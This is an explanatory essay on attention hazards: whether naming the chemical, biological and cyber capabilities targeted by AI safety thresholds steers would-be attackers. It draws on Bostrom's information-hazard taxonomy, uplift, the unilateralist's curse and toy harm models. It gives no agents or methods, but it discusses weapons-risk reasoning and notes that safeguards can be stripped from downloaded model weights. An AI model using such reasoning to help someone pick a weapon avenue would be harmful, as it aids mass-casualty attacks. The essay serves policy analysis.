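# Attention hazards from naming the capabilities that AI safety thresholds target

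## Capability thresholds and the idea of an attention hazard

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model's developer or a regulator requires stronger safeguards. Companies that build the most advanced models set thresholds for a few abilities that could contribute to disasters, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and test how close each model comes to them. The first company adopted the practice in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve had published safety policies, nine of them with capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to post on their websites how they define and assess the thresholds they use.

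Publishing a threshold identifies an ability as dangerous, which makes some biosecurity specialists uneasy. A warning meant for governments and citizens also reaches people looking for ways to do harm, who may learn from it what is worth trying. Specialists call this risk an attention hazard. Others reply that these dangers are common knowledge and that silence about them mainly hurts defenders and the public.

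Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets one such threshold for "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production" in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain weapons of this kind that could do catastrophic damage, and to use them. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. For models at this level, Anthropic promises filters on what the model will answer, access controls, a continuing search for ways around the filters, and protection against theft. The policy's description of the threshold identifies a kind of harm, the people who might cause it, and roughly how much help would be too much, but it doesn't name a particular chemical or biological agent or a method.

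Even so, developers set a threshold like this only after a long process of narrowing down possible dangers. They start from threat models, which METR describes as plausible pathways from an AI system to catastrophic harm. Google DeepMind, for instance, identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and then works out the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for each. Readers of the resulting threshold learn which dangers a group of well-informed people thought were worst. In this debate, "naming" means saying publicly that a specific capability is dangerous, whether it covers a whole field or a single technique. Developers can hardly avoid some naming, because outsiders cannot check whether a company is keeping to a threshold they are not allowed to read.

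### Information hazards and how they travel

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, though that can hurt people too. Because the hazard is a risk, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe, as Convergence Analysis' *what are information hazards* points out. Calling something an information hazard therefore does not settle whether to publish it. Bostrom catalogued the ways knowledge can do damage, but he left open how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits.

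He sorted the hazards partly by the mode in which the information travels. Five of his six modes bear on thresholds, and a street of forty houses with a burglar at one end is enough to tell them apart. (The sixth concerns vivid wording that stirs up feelings a dry account would leave alone.)

A data hazard is a risk that comes from specific details, such as the code for the burglar alarm at number 12 on the street. Bostrom's own examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.

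An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without further help. For example, a burglar who learns that people hide spare keys near their front doors benefits even if nobody tells him where any key is. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb. He added that merely demonstrating that such a bomb is possible could encourage someone else to build one.

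An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea or fact, even one that is already public. Suppose nobody reads the town hall's public register of insured valuables until a worried neighbour does, and pins up a notice saying that number 12 holds more jewellery than the rest of the street combined. The notice contains no new information, but it saves a burglar the time of searching the register or, more likely, gives him a plan he would never have gone looking for.

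A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy without anyone explaining it. For example, an apprentice who follows an experienced burglar learns the order of work and when to leave. Bostrom had in mind bad role models, as well as processes and organisational structures that a rival can imitate.

A signalling hazard comes from what an action reveals about the person who takes it. If only one house on a street has steel shutters, a burglar may infer that the owner keeps jewellery there, even if the owner has never mentioned it. A blacked-out line in a safety document could work in the same way, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea has reason to think it worth having. Bostrom treated this case under attention hazards. The two categories overlap here because concealing an idea reveals what the concealer believes about it and also draws the adversary's interest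 to it.

Bostrom's definition of an attention hazard includes ideas and data that are "already 'known'". On his account, someone who wants to do harm faces a vast search among possible methods, and they may never notice information that has been in the open literature for decades. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, written for people taking a course on pandemics, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) were wary of amplifying public but relatively obscure information, but thought it generally safe to discuss what is already well known. Public information ranges from a table in an unread thesis to the front page of a newspaper, and much of the argument about thresholds is about where in that range they fall.

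### Telling someone how, and telling someone what

Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with a piece of help than without it. Developers define their weapons thresholds in terms of uplift. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's entry as measuring the help a novice gets from a model against the tools available in 2021. The alarm code gives the burglar uplift, but the notice about number 12 does not, because knowing which door to try doesn't make him any better at getting through it.

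Crawford, Adamson and Ladish made the same distinction for biology in *Bioinfohazards*. They separated cases where a bad actor gets a new idea from cases where he gets the details he needs to carry out an idea he already has.

Some invented numbers show what hangs on the difference. Say that the burglar picks one of the forty houses at random and succeeds in three attempts out of ten. The chance that he robs number 12 is 1/40 × 0.3, or 0.75 per cent. Give him the alarm code, and suppose for the moment that he still picks at random. His chance of success there rises to 0.9, and the risk to number 12 triples to 2.25 per cent. Now take the code away and put up the notice, so that he picks number 12 half the time. His skill is unchanged, yet the risk is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent. With code and notice together it reaches 45 per cent. In general:

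expected harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × damage if it does

Attention changes the first factor, and uplift changes the second. If the whole town already knows that a jeweller lives at number 12, the burglar would have gone there half the time even without the notice, so the notice adds nothing. Those who think the dangers behind the thresholds are common knowledge take this view of naming them. When the notice does change the burglar's choice, it draws him away from the other thirty-nine houses, so its net effect depends on what he would otherwise have done. A warning might even reduce the harm if it steers an attacker from something easy towards something he is likely to fail at.

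The two factors are hard to separate in practice. A burglar who receives the alarm code for number 12 also learns which house to target. A deeper difficulty follows from a point in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018): when a harmful project needs several pieces of knowledge, the one that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous. Sometimes that piece is a laboratory skill, which a name can't convey. But if it is the insight that something can be done at all, naming it supplies most of the help.

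Research on uplift can itself create an attention hazard. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that language models can enable people with limited bioscience training to perform at or above expert level on biological tasks done at a computer. The authors described this finding as a potential attention hazard, because it gave people who had thought such work was beyond them a reason to reconsider. They published it anyway, arguing that concealment would obscure a fast-changing risk and hold back governance, training and access controls.

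### How specific a name is

People who argue over whether to "name" a capability often have different levels of detail in mind. Four levels cover most cases.

| Level | On the street | In biology |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Burglary is a problem | AI models could help people misuse biology |
| Class of threat | Burglars come in through back windows | A model could help novices make known biological weapons |
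| Technique | One common window catch opens from outside | A particular method of producing a particular agent |
| Step | The tool and the movement that open the catch | A single instruction within that method |

Anthropic's threshold sits at the second level. At each lower level, a name narrows the attacker's search more and also begins to provide uplift. At the lowest level, naming a step teaches it. Attention hazard in its pure form occurs at the upper and middle levels. It is probably worst when a name is specific enough to shorten the search and obscure enough to be new to the listener.

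Whether a topic is hazardous can depend on how much detail is given. Bakerlee and Alexanian were willing to let course participants discuss the fact that some companies selling synthetic DNA do not screen their orders adequately, but wrote that a list of those companies would be an information hazard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which reflects discussions among the large AI developers in the forum, draws a similar distinction. It would make the scientific domain of a test public but share fully specified threat models only with trusted experts.

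### Naming, redacting and leaving out

A publisher can handle a name in three ways, whatever the level of detail. With full naming, the publisher states the name, as when the neighbour who has read the register writes "number 12" on the notice. With visible redaction, the publisher withholds the name but lets readers see that something is missing, as when the neighbour writes that one house in the street, which he will not identify, holds a fortune in jewellery. With silent omission, the publisher gives no sign that there was anything to withhold, as when the neighbour puts up no notice.

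Anthropic regularly assesses the dangers of its models in Risk Reports. It has committed to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public versions and aims to give a brief reason for each. The reason may be public safety, legal duties, trade secrets or personal privacy. A redaction alone is therefore weak evidence that the hidden text is dangerous, though the evidence is stronger if the stated reason is public safety.

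Silent omission avoids that signal. Bakerlee and Alexanian recommended something similar for conversations, where a participant who fears that the discussion is drifting toward a hazardous topic may do best to change the subject without explaining why. They were concerned about the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something makes more people look for it. But silent omission reduces accountability, because readers cannot challenge a decision to withhold information if they do not know about it.

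A developer can make a different choice at each level of detail. For example, it might name the field and the class of threat in full, mark the technique as redacted, and not mention the steps at all.

### What the two sides disagree about

Bostrom closed his paper with two possible responses to information hazards, one that would let society discourage or even impede some lines of inquiry and one that would stay loyal to open inquiry on balance, and he did not choose between them. Specialists still divide along much the same line. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports on biological testing may raise awareness of misuse and so increase the risks that the tests are there to measure. On the other side, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) holds that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, especially where other AI systems have already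 demonstrated those risks. Crawford and colleagues complain that people shut down conversations about biological risk even when the information is already available, and that those looking for solutions lose by it. When the careers charity 80,000 Hours put the matter to more than a dozen biosecurity experts for *How can we manage infohazards in biosecurity?*, one wanted more open discussion of threats in order to reduce the risks, and another wanted public disclosure only when absolutely necessary. Nobody in this dispute wants to publish recipes, and few would keep the whole subject secret. Much of what divides them comes down to four questions that evidence can at least partly answer:

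1. **Do attackers follow warnings?** If people who want to cause mass harm choose their weapons by listening to what their enemies fear, a published threshold could steer them. If they choose according to what they can buy, build or already know how to use, it has little to work on.
2. **Do redactions reveal what they hide?** A marked gap shows that something is missing. Whether a reader can also work out what it is depends on the surrounding text and on what else is public.
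3. **What has withholding achieved?** Biologists have faced this choice with dangerous results of their own. Their experience bears on whether secrecy kept knowledge from attackers, and on what it cost the people trying to develop countermeasures.
4. **Does AI change the need for pointers?** Bostrom's attacker had to search for a promising avenue himself or wait for someone to point one out. An attacker with a capable model might hand the search to the model, unless its safeguards stop him.

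## The case that naming a capability directs attackers to it

People who want to cause mass harm have more options than they can investigate, and Bostrom argued that drawing attention to the most potent few makes their search much easier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker could pursue any of 200 avenues, four of which would suit him, and needs a month to assess each one. Searching in random order, he would examine about 40 on average before finding one of the four, which would take more than three years. If an expert panel publishes the eight avenues that worry it most, and the four are among them, he would need about two months. The list cuts his search time by about 95 per cent, even though half of it is useless to him and none of it is secret.

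### What experts add to a public fact

An attacker may already have come across a dangerous possibility in a journal and done nothing about it. The scientific literature contains many alarming ideas that wouldn't work, and someone without training can't easily tell them from the ones that would. When specialists announce that a particular possibility frightens them, the attacker learns that they take it seriously and how they rank it against other dangers.

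A warning also reveals what defenders fear, which is often where they are weakest. Bostrom concluded that the better defenders focus their discussions on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful those discussions become to an enemy. In his example, a society that talks mostly about defending itself against viruses suggests to its enemies that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals.

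Terrorists have a further reason to pay attention, because they may want to frighten people as much as to kill them. When experts say publicly that they fear a weapon, they begin to spread that fear before anyone has built it. Lewis and colleagues saw a related danger in public rows over whether scientists should have released a result, because these rows publicise the result, show bad actors which approaches experts consider most dangerous, and reward people who seek notoriety.

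Journalists can carry a warning much further than intended. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) recounts that after scientists published methods for making a poxvirus, media coverage spelled out the implications and spread them efficiently.

### Weighing disclosure in biology

Lewis and colleagues at Oxford and Johns Hopkins objected to treating every such case as a contest between openness and secrecy. They argued that the hazard posed by a piece of biological information depends partly on who might misuse it. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, defenders can share an easily discovered danger widely, because those attackers probably know about it already or soon will. But publicising even an easily discovered danger is risky when the likely attackers are numerous and unsophisticated, since many of them would never have discovered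 it alone.

An expert who finds an idea obvious is a poor judge of whether it is obvious to a novice, and weapons thresholds like Anthropic's are meant to address the risk from novices. This is the worried side's best answer to the objection that a danger is already public.

Several of their other points also apply to naming a capability. They thought that information can substitute for other resources, so an attacker gains most from information that replaces what he lacks. A pointer replaces time and expert judgement, which a small group is likely to lack. They also warned that a hazard can grow, so if a technique is about to become much cheaper, a publisher should consider how dangerous the information will be then as well as now. Finally, they thought uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it tends to do more harm than overestimating it.

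They still saw reasons to disclose. Information is highly hazardous only if it adds significantly to what is already widely available, they wrote, and a broad warning may not. They pointed out that withholding information makes well-meaning researchers more likely to cause harm by accident and leaves defenders less able to respond. Their rule was to disclose in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. But they thought the case for raising the alarm might have to be stronger when the worst outcome would threaten civilisation.

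Another reason for caution is that a publisher can release withheld information later but cannot recall it once it is out. Sharing information privately offers only partial protection. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) reports the view of one consulted expert that information is very hard to control once a government has it, even if it was shared on a "need-to-know" basis.

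Irreversibility is a good reason to wait when waiting does little harm. But silence can also have irreversible effects, because a warning that would have changed a technology's design while it was new may be useless once the whole world depends on it. Public attention is also less permanent than a blueprint because it fades, though that helps little if even one attacker has already taken note.

### When any one of many can speak

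A publisher deciding whether to name a danger is rarely the only one who could name it. Suppose some scientists accidentally create a very dangerous pathogen. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) used a story like this to introduce the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can act alone, the group acts whenever its most optimistic member thinks it should.

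Their model shows how strong the effect is. Each of N people estimates the value of disclosing something, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Everyone wants the best for the world and discloses only if their own estimate is above zero. Suppose that disclosure is in fact harmful, and let p be the chance that a given person misjudges it as beneficial. Then

chance that someone discloses = 1 − (1 − p)^N

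If the errors follow a bell curve and the true harm equals one standard deviation, p is about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one person discloses is then about 50 per cent in a group of four, 58 per cent in a group of five and 87 per cent in a group of twelve, the number of companies that METR counted with published safety policies. The group goes wrong even though nobody in the model is reckless, selfish or biased towards speaking, because the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

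Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether one team's creation of the horsepox virus was an instance of the unilateralist's curse, since one scientist in a hundred pursuing work better left alone could be enough to cause terrible harm. Bostrom and colleagues gave an older example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* believed that secrecy shielded nuclear policy from public scrutiny, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

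As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can require a margin of safety. In a version of the model where good and bad disclosures are equally common, each of two potential disclosers should speak only if the estimated benefit exceeds about half the standard deviation of the error in their estimates. With four potential disclosers, it should exceed a full standard deviation. They can also vote, or imagine how a vote would go. But asking others whether to share hazardous information may require sharing it.

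The unilateralist's curse is a weaker argument for silence about thresholds than it first appears. The twelve companies read one another's policies and consult many of the same experts, so their errors are not independent, and the true figure for them would be below 87 per cent. The model also assumes that disclosure is harmful. If disclosure is beneficial, it does no damage when the most optimistic member speaks. The curse can also make a group say too little. When a warning needs everyone's agreement, as a joint statement by several companies would, the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues discussed the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War and would probably have stayed silent if he had deferred to colleagues with the same access. They replied that successful acts of defiance may be easier to remember than harmful ones.

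### How the concern reached AI evaluation

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, describes how developers might test for the capabilities that safety thresholds target. It appeared in the year the first AI company adopted such thresholds. The paper warns that these tests could do harm, because the results might demonstrate new offensive technologies, and publishing them could encourage investment in weapons programmes, cyberattacks or the digital oppression of citizens. It repeats a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible, and advises developers, researchers and auditors to be careful about sharing results.

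The analogy describes an idea hazard more than an attention hazard. A government that learned in 1945 that the bomb worked gained decisive new information, whereas a reader of a threshold learns only that a company thinks an ability would be dangerous if a model had it. A published test result showing that a model has the ability is a closer parallel to the news about the bomb. Shevlane and colleagues also had different readers in mind from the novices in most biosecurity arguments, since states carry out most weapons programmes and digital oppression.

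They also worried about the testing materials. Someone could strengthen a dangerous ability by training a model on questions written to detect it. Techniques for drawing out a model's hidden skills would help anyone who wanted to do the same with a similar model. Both hazards provide uplift, and a developer can avoid them without concealing which ability the test measures.

Shevlane and colleagues published a table describing nine dangerous capabilities, among them cyber-offence, manipulation and weapons acquisition. They wanted some tests to be easy for non-specialists to understand, to create common knowledge of the risks, and they recommended demonstrations for policymakers and the public. For reports between rival developers, one option they suggested was to disclose only that a model had passed certain thresholds, set high enough to avoid revealing fine detail. They were mainly concerned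 there that a company would cut corners on safety if it learned that it was falling behind.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar division. It openly lists cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge among the abilities to assess, and treats some research on assessing them as an area of mutual interest. It describes work on methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system as potentially "sensitive to share". Both documents therefore support caution about results and methods much more than caution about names. The fear that a name alone could steer an attacker comes more from biosecurity.

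### A model of the trade-off

A warning can attract attackers and help defenders at the same time. To compare the two effects, let A be the number of would-be attackers in a year, q the share of them who choose a particular avenue, s the chance that each of those succeeds, and L the loss from a success. A subscript 0 marks the value before someone names the avenue, and a 1 the value afterwards. Then

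extra expected harm = A × (q₁·s₁ − q₀·s₀) × L

Naming reduces harm only if q₁·s₁ is smaller than q₀·s₀. If the warning multiplies the number of attempts by some factor, defenders have to cut the attackers' chance of success by a larger factor.

The following figures are illustrative and do not estimate any real threat. Of 100 would-be attackers, 2 per cent would choose a particular method of attack without a public warning about it. Each of them has a 3 per cent chance of success, and a success kills 1,000 people, so the expected toll is 60 deaths a year. A public warning then raises the share who choose the method to 6 per cent. If defenders do nothing, the toll rises to 180. If they halve the chance of success, the toll is 90, which is still higher than it was before the warning. The warning saves lives only if defenders cut the chance of success to below 1 per cent, less than a third of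 its original level.

| Share choosing the avenue after the warning (2% before) | Chance of success at which naming breaks even (3% before) | Cut that defenders need |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.0% | one third |
| 4% | 1.5% | one half |
| 6% | 1.0% | two thirds |
| 20% | 0.3% | nine tenths |

The proportional rise in q, the share of attackers who favour an avenue, matters more than the absolute rise. If a warning raises the share from 30 to 31 per cent, defenders can offset it by reducing the attackers' chance of success by about 3 per cent. If the share rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent, they need a 95 per cent reduction. A warning is therefore easy to justify when the danger is already notorious, but hard to justify for an obscure one unless a very good defence is available.

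A and L affect how much is at stake, but not whether a warning helps or harms. Someone who argues for silence because the weapon could kill millions has shown only that a mistake in either direction would be grave. A better argument for caution, which follows from the formula, is that naming can at most remove the harm that would have happened anyway, which in the example is 60 deaths a year, but it can add far more harm than that because q could rise many times over. Suppose a publisher thinks a warning is equally likely to leave q unchanged or to raise it to 20 per cent. With defences unchanged, the average of those two outcomes is 270 extra deaths a year. This gives some support to the view of Lewis and colleagues that uncertainty calls for caution.

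The reply is that the number of deaths may rise above 60. If a technology is becoming cheaper and easier to use, more attackers will discover this method for themselves, and more of them will succeed. A warning should therefore be judged against the harm in later years if nobody gives one, which could be far larger than the harm today.

Timing also matters, because attackers can respond to a warning at once while defenders may need years to build laboratories, pass laws or develop a vaccine. If q triples immediately and s stays at 3 per cent for two years before falling to 0.5 per cent, the first two years bring 240 extra deaths. After that, deaths fall to 30 a year instead of the 60 expected without the warning, so it takes eight more years to offset the extra deaths. Defenders who could prepare privately before the announcement would prevent many of them.

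The formula leaves out what the redirected attackers would otherwise have done. If each of the four in the main example would instead have attempted something with a 30 per cent chance of killing ten people, the warning prevents 12 expected deaths elsewhere, and the net increase falls from 120 to 108. The correction is small because the new avenue is much deadlier. If the two avenues were similarly deadly, it could determine whether the warning raises or lowers expected deaths.

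Some institutions now make a rougher version of this calculation. Atanda and colleagues designed their framework for a biosecurity centre at the research organisation RAND, whose work includes AI in biology. Researchers first consider whether their project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type, or amplify an existing hazard. Amplifying a hazard would include drawing attention to public information. If the project continues, they score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5. The two scores lead to one of four recommendations: take no action, publish without the hazardous details, share the results only with selected people, or do not do the research.

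Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are crudest for small probabilities, where likelihoods of 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent can fall into the same category. Attention hazards probably involve probabilities this small. In the example above, the chance that any given attacker succeeds by the named avenue triples from 0.06 to 0.18 per cent, but the likelihood score would not change.

### What the argument assumes about attackers

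Much of this case is logic or arithmetic. A short list is quicker to search than a long one, and three times as many attempts at the same success rate do three times the damage. Only the rise in q needs evidence, since it depends on whether experts' public statements change which weapons people who intend mass harm choose.

A warning can sway an attacker only if he is undecided, hears it, believes it and is willing to act on it. Someone who reads the technical literature widely has probably already met the idea and either adopted or rejected it, though expert alarm might make him reconsider. Someone who reads very little will never open a company's safety policy, although he may see a headline about it. Someone who has settled on a method because he has the materials, the training or an ideological attachment to it is no longer searching, so a warning can't shorten his search. Even an undecided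 attacker is unlikely to work through 200 avenues in random order, as he does in the opening example. He may try what is familiar and stop at the first option that seems good enough.

A warning is therefore most likely to influence people who follow the subject closely enough to notice it but not closely enough to have already known its content. They are also likely to be less competent than the people who would have found the avenue unaided. If the two original attackers in the example keep their 3 per cent chance of success, but the four whom the warning attracts each have only a 0.3 per cent chance, the increase in expected deaths shrinks from 120 to 12, even if defenders do nothing. AI makes this less reassuring, because the weapons thresholds describe models that could bring a novice's chance of success much closer to an expert's.

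Lewis and colleagues cited Japan's biological weapons programme before and during the Second World War, and al-Qaeda's half a century later, as evidence that public fear influences attackers. By their account, an enemy's concern about biological weapons helped to start each programme. These attackers were a state and an organised terrorist group with the means to follow up a hint, rather than lone novices, and the hint in each case identified only biological weapons in general.

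## The case that dangerous capabilities are already well known

People who reject the attention-hazard argument make three separate claims, each of which can be stated in terms of the harm model. The redundancy argument is that attackers had already heard of the named avenue, so q, the share who choose it, is about the same after naming (q₁) as before (q₀). The bottleneck argument is that s, the chance that an attacker succeeds, is tiny because attackers lack skill and materials, and hearing a name does not raise it. The cost-of-silence argument is that naming lowers s, because defenders do better when they know what to prepare for. Someone can accept any one of these arguments without the others, and in places they conflict.

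### What attackers can already read

Governments publish lists of the biological agents they consider dangerous, and these lists, like AI safety thresholds, have to be public to work. The United States has a list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that it regulates most tightly. The Australia Group, an association of states that coordinates export controls, has another, which Denmark uses to decide which organisms and materials need a licence. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, a 2026 paper, traces such lists to the state weapons programmes of the twentieth century, which concentrated on a fairly small set of agents. Officials still consider an agent's place in those programmes when deciding whether to list it.

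An attacker looking for names therefore has better sources than an AI company's safety policy. The lists identify individual agents, while Anthropic's threshold mentions only chemical and biological weapons in general. The general warning is also in the news. ABC7 told its Los Angeles audience in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) that the company had stopped people using its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found that the lower biological thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all express the same general idea, so anyone who has read one learns little about weapons from the other two.

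If this is right, a new threshold barely changes q. If it raised the share of attackers who choose the avenue from 2 to 2.1 per cent, defenders would need to reduce the attackers' chance of success by only about 5 per cent to offset the increase.

The virologist Peter Palese made a similar argument about much more specific information. In 2012, while a US advisory board was recommending that two teams withhold details of their bird flu experiments, Palese and Taia Wang published an article that virology.ws' *H5N1 facts not fear* (2012) summarises. They thought the board's choice of papers looked arbitrary, because journals had printed important influenza findings in 2005 and 2006 and had just printed a government laboratory's study that closely resembled the disputed work in principle. They also denied that anyone could realistically make a weapon from the data, which is a claim about s.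 And they thought the official death rate for the virus was far too high because it left out mild cases, which is a claim about L, the loss from a successful attack. Peter Doherty and Paul Thomas argued that winter that full publication would add little to a risk of misuse that was already vanishingly small, according to BioMed Central's *Transmissible H5N1* (2012).

The main reply is that an idea can be public without being salient. Each new discussion can make a known idea more prominent, and Bostrom suggested the "buzz" around an idea as one sign of how much an adversary might gain from it. An official list kept for licensing has little buzz, and a novice can't tell from it which entries worry experts most. For example, to show that comparable findings were already in print, Palese and Wang had to collect them in one article and explain what the findings had in common, which helps any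 reader who had not made the connection.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) raises a different objection. Researchers often excuse a risky publication because it adds little to what others have published or soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude that consideration and ask what decision a researcher would want the whole field to adopt. If twelve safety policies each raise the share of attackers who choose a given avenue of attack by 0.1 percentage points, together they raise it from 2 per cent to 3.2 per cent. Yet every company can truthfully say that its own policy made almost no difference.

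The argument that naming a capability reveals nothing new is a good one for biological weapons as a class, because governments and newspapers named them long before any AI company had a threshold. It is weaker for more specific names, and for anything that AI has only recently made feasible, since lists drawn up from old weapons programmes would not include it.

### What attackers lack

Much of the bottleneck argument comes from social scientists who study how laboratories work. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, complained that warnings about bioterrorism dwell on materials and digital information and overlook tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. A published threshold conveys none of this knowledge. Some of it could be written down, but nobody has been willing or able to do so. Some is physical skill, learned through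 trial and error or from a teacher. Some belongs to a team and develops when people with different training work together.

Jefferson and colleagues looked for evidence among people who do such work legally and with plenty of help. Undergraduates in the iGEM competition engineer living organisms under the guidance of senior academics. Researchers who followed some of the teams saw experiments fail repeatedly. One student had hoped to combine computer modelling with laboratory work, but gave up the laboratory after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics. Jefferson and colleagues also reported an analogy from a workshop they held, that aircraft are built systematically from well-understood parts, but that doesn't mean a member of the public can build and fly one.

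Terrorists seem to have had the same trouble. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* reviews research on would-be bioterrorists and found that studies of what they actually did always stressed their difficulties. It cites work on Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to develop biological weapons. That work suggested that biological weapons take more hands-on skill than chemical ones, which a chemist might be able to make with the right documents. The bottleneck argument is therefore less reassuring about chemical weapons, which Anthropic's threshold also covers.

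*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* breaks a biological attack into six stages. Information is the main barrier only at the first, when the attacker chooses an agent and makes a plan. The later stages depend mostly on materials, practised skill, physical delivery and getting past the institutions that watch for such attacks. Since the attacker has to complete every stage, the chances multiply. To use invented numbers, let the chance be one half at the first stage and one in five at each of the others:

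chance of success = 0.5 × 0.2⁵ = 0.016 per cent

Even a pointer that made the first stage certain would only double the total to 0.032 per cent, or about one in 3,000.

A value of s this low changes the result of the earlier example, in which a warning raised the number of attackers choosing an avenue from two to six. If each has a 0.01 per cent chance of success instead of 3 per cent, the expected toll before the warning is 0.2 deaths a year instead of 60, and the warning adds 0.4. Suppose the warning also prevents 12 deaths elsewhere, as before, by diverting the four extra attackers from other plans. It then saves lives overall, because it draws them into a project that is almost certain to fail.

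That result depends on L as well as s. If a successful attack would kill ten million people rather than 1,000, the original two attackers are expected to kill 2,000 people a year even with a 0.01 per cent chance of success, and the warning adds another 4,000. If the bottleneck argument is right, naming also has less benefit, because defenders gain little from preparing for attackers who almost never succeed, unless they expect s to rise.

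The overall chance could rise quickly because the chances at each stage are multiplied together. If an attacker's chances at each of the five later stages double to two in five, the overall chance rises 32-fold, to about 0.5 per cent. The calculation also assumes only one route through each stage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that a single chain understates the danger when there are several. An attacker with three independent routes through a stage, each with a one in five chance of working, has a 49 per cent chance that at least one works. The bottleneck also varies with the attacker. Lewis and colleagues noted that information can be harmless if a terrorist has it but hazardous if a rogue state does.

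Before language models became widely used, specialists were arguing about how long the bottleneck would last. Jefferson and colleagues quoted the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, who in 2009 had called synthetic biology a "well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Developers no longer count on the bottleneck to keep their models safe. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally declared its lower chemical and biological threshold crossed, as a precaution. OpenAI later treated GPT-5 as having reached its equivalent threshold, although it said it had no definitive evidence. Trials of novices working with AI models now test the bottleneck more directly. But the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks remains confidential to prevent misuse, so the public cannot easily check reassuring claims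 about the bottleneck.

### Should safety depend on secrecy?

Computer security specialists have long objected to relying on an opponent's ignorance. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, that the security of a cipher should rest entirely on its keys and its designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Every secret is a possible point of failure, so a designer should have as few as possible and make them easy to replace. Keys suit this purpose because an army can change a stolen key overnight, while replacing a stolen design may take years.

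By the same reasoning, a country that is safe only while nobody thinks of a particular attack depends on a secret it cannot replace. It should build defences that would work even if attackers had read everything. This is good advice for defenders, but it does not follow that anyone should publish ideas for attacks. Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that the enemy knows how their system works, and an army that follows his advice can still keep its cipher machines secret.

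AI researchers have borrowed arguments from computer security before. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Some researchers who favoured openness replied that attackers would easily build their own model and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these researchers had borrowed too readily from computer security, where a company can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also quite likely to find a software flaw on their own, so they learn less from its disclosure.

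Biological vulnerabilities have no quick patch. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and decades of work have not produced a vaccine for HIV. Shevlane and Dafoe found the same difficulty with door locks. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and the only complete remedy the researcher could offer owners was to give up master keys.

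One defence against the misuse of AI does resemble patching software. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change the filters as soon as it learns of a gap. This doesn't work for a model whose weights people have downloaded, because they can remove the safeguards.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, explained why soldiers and programmers have reached opposite conclusions about secrecy. It works best against a first attack and worst when attackers can probe a defence cheaply and often. Hackers can try a firewall thousands of times and learn from each failure. A group planning a biological attack gets few attempts, and each is slow and expensive, so its position is closer to that of an army approaching a minefield. Swire sorted disclosures by how much they help each side:

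| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain much |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain | Open source |
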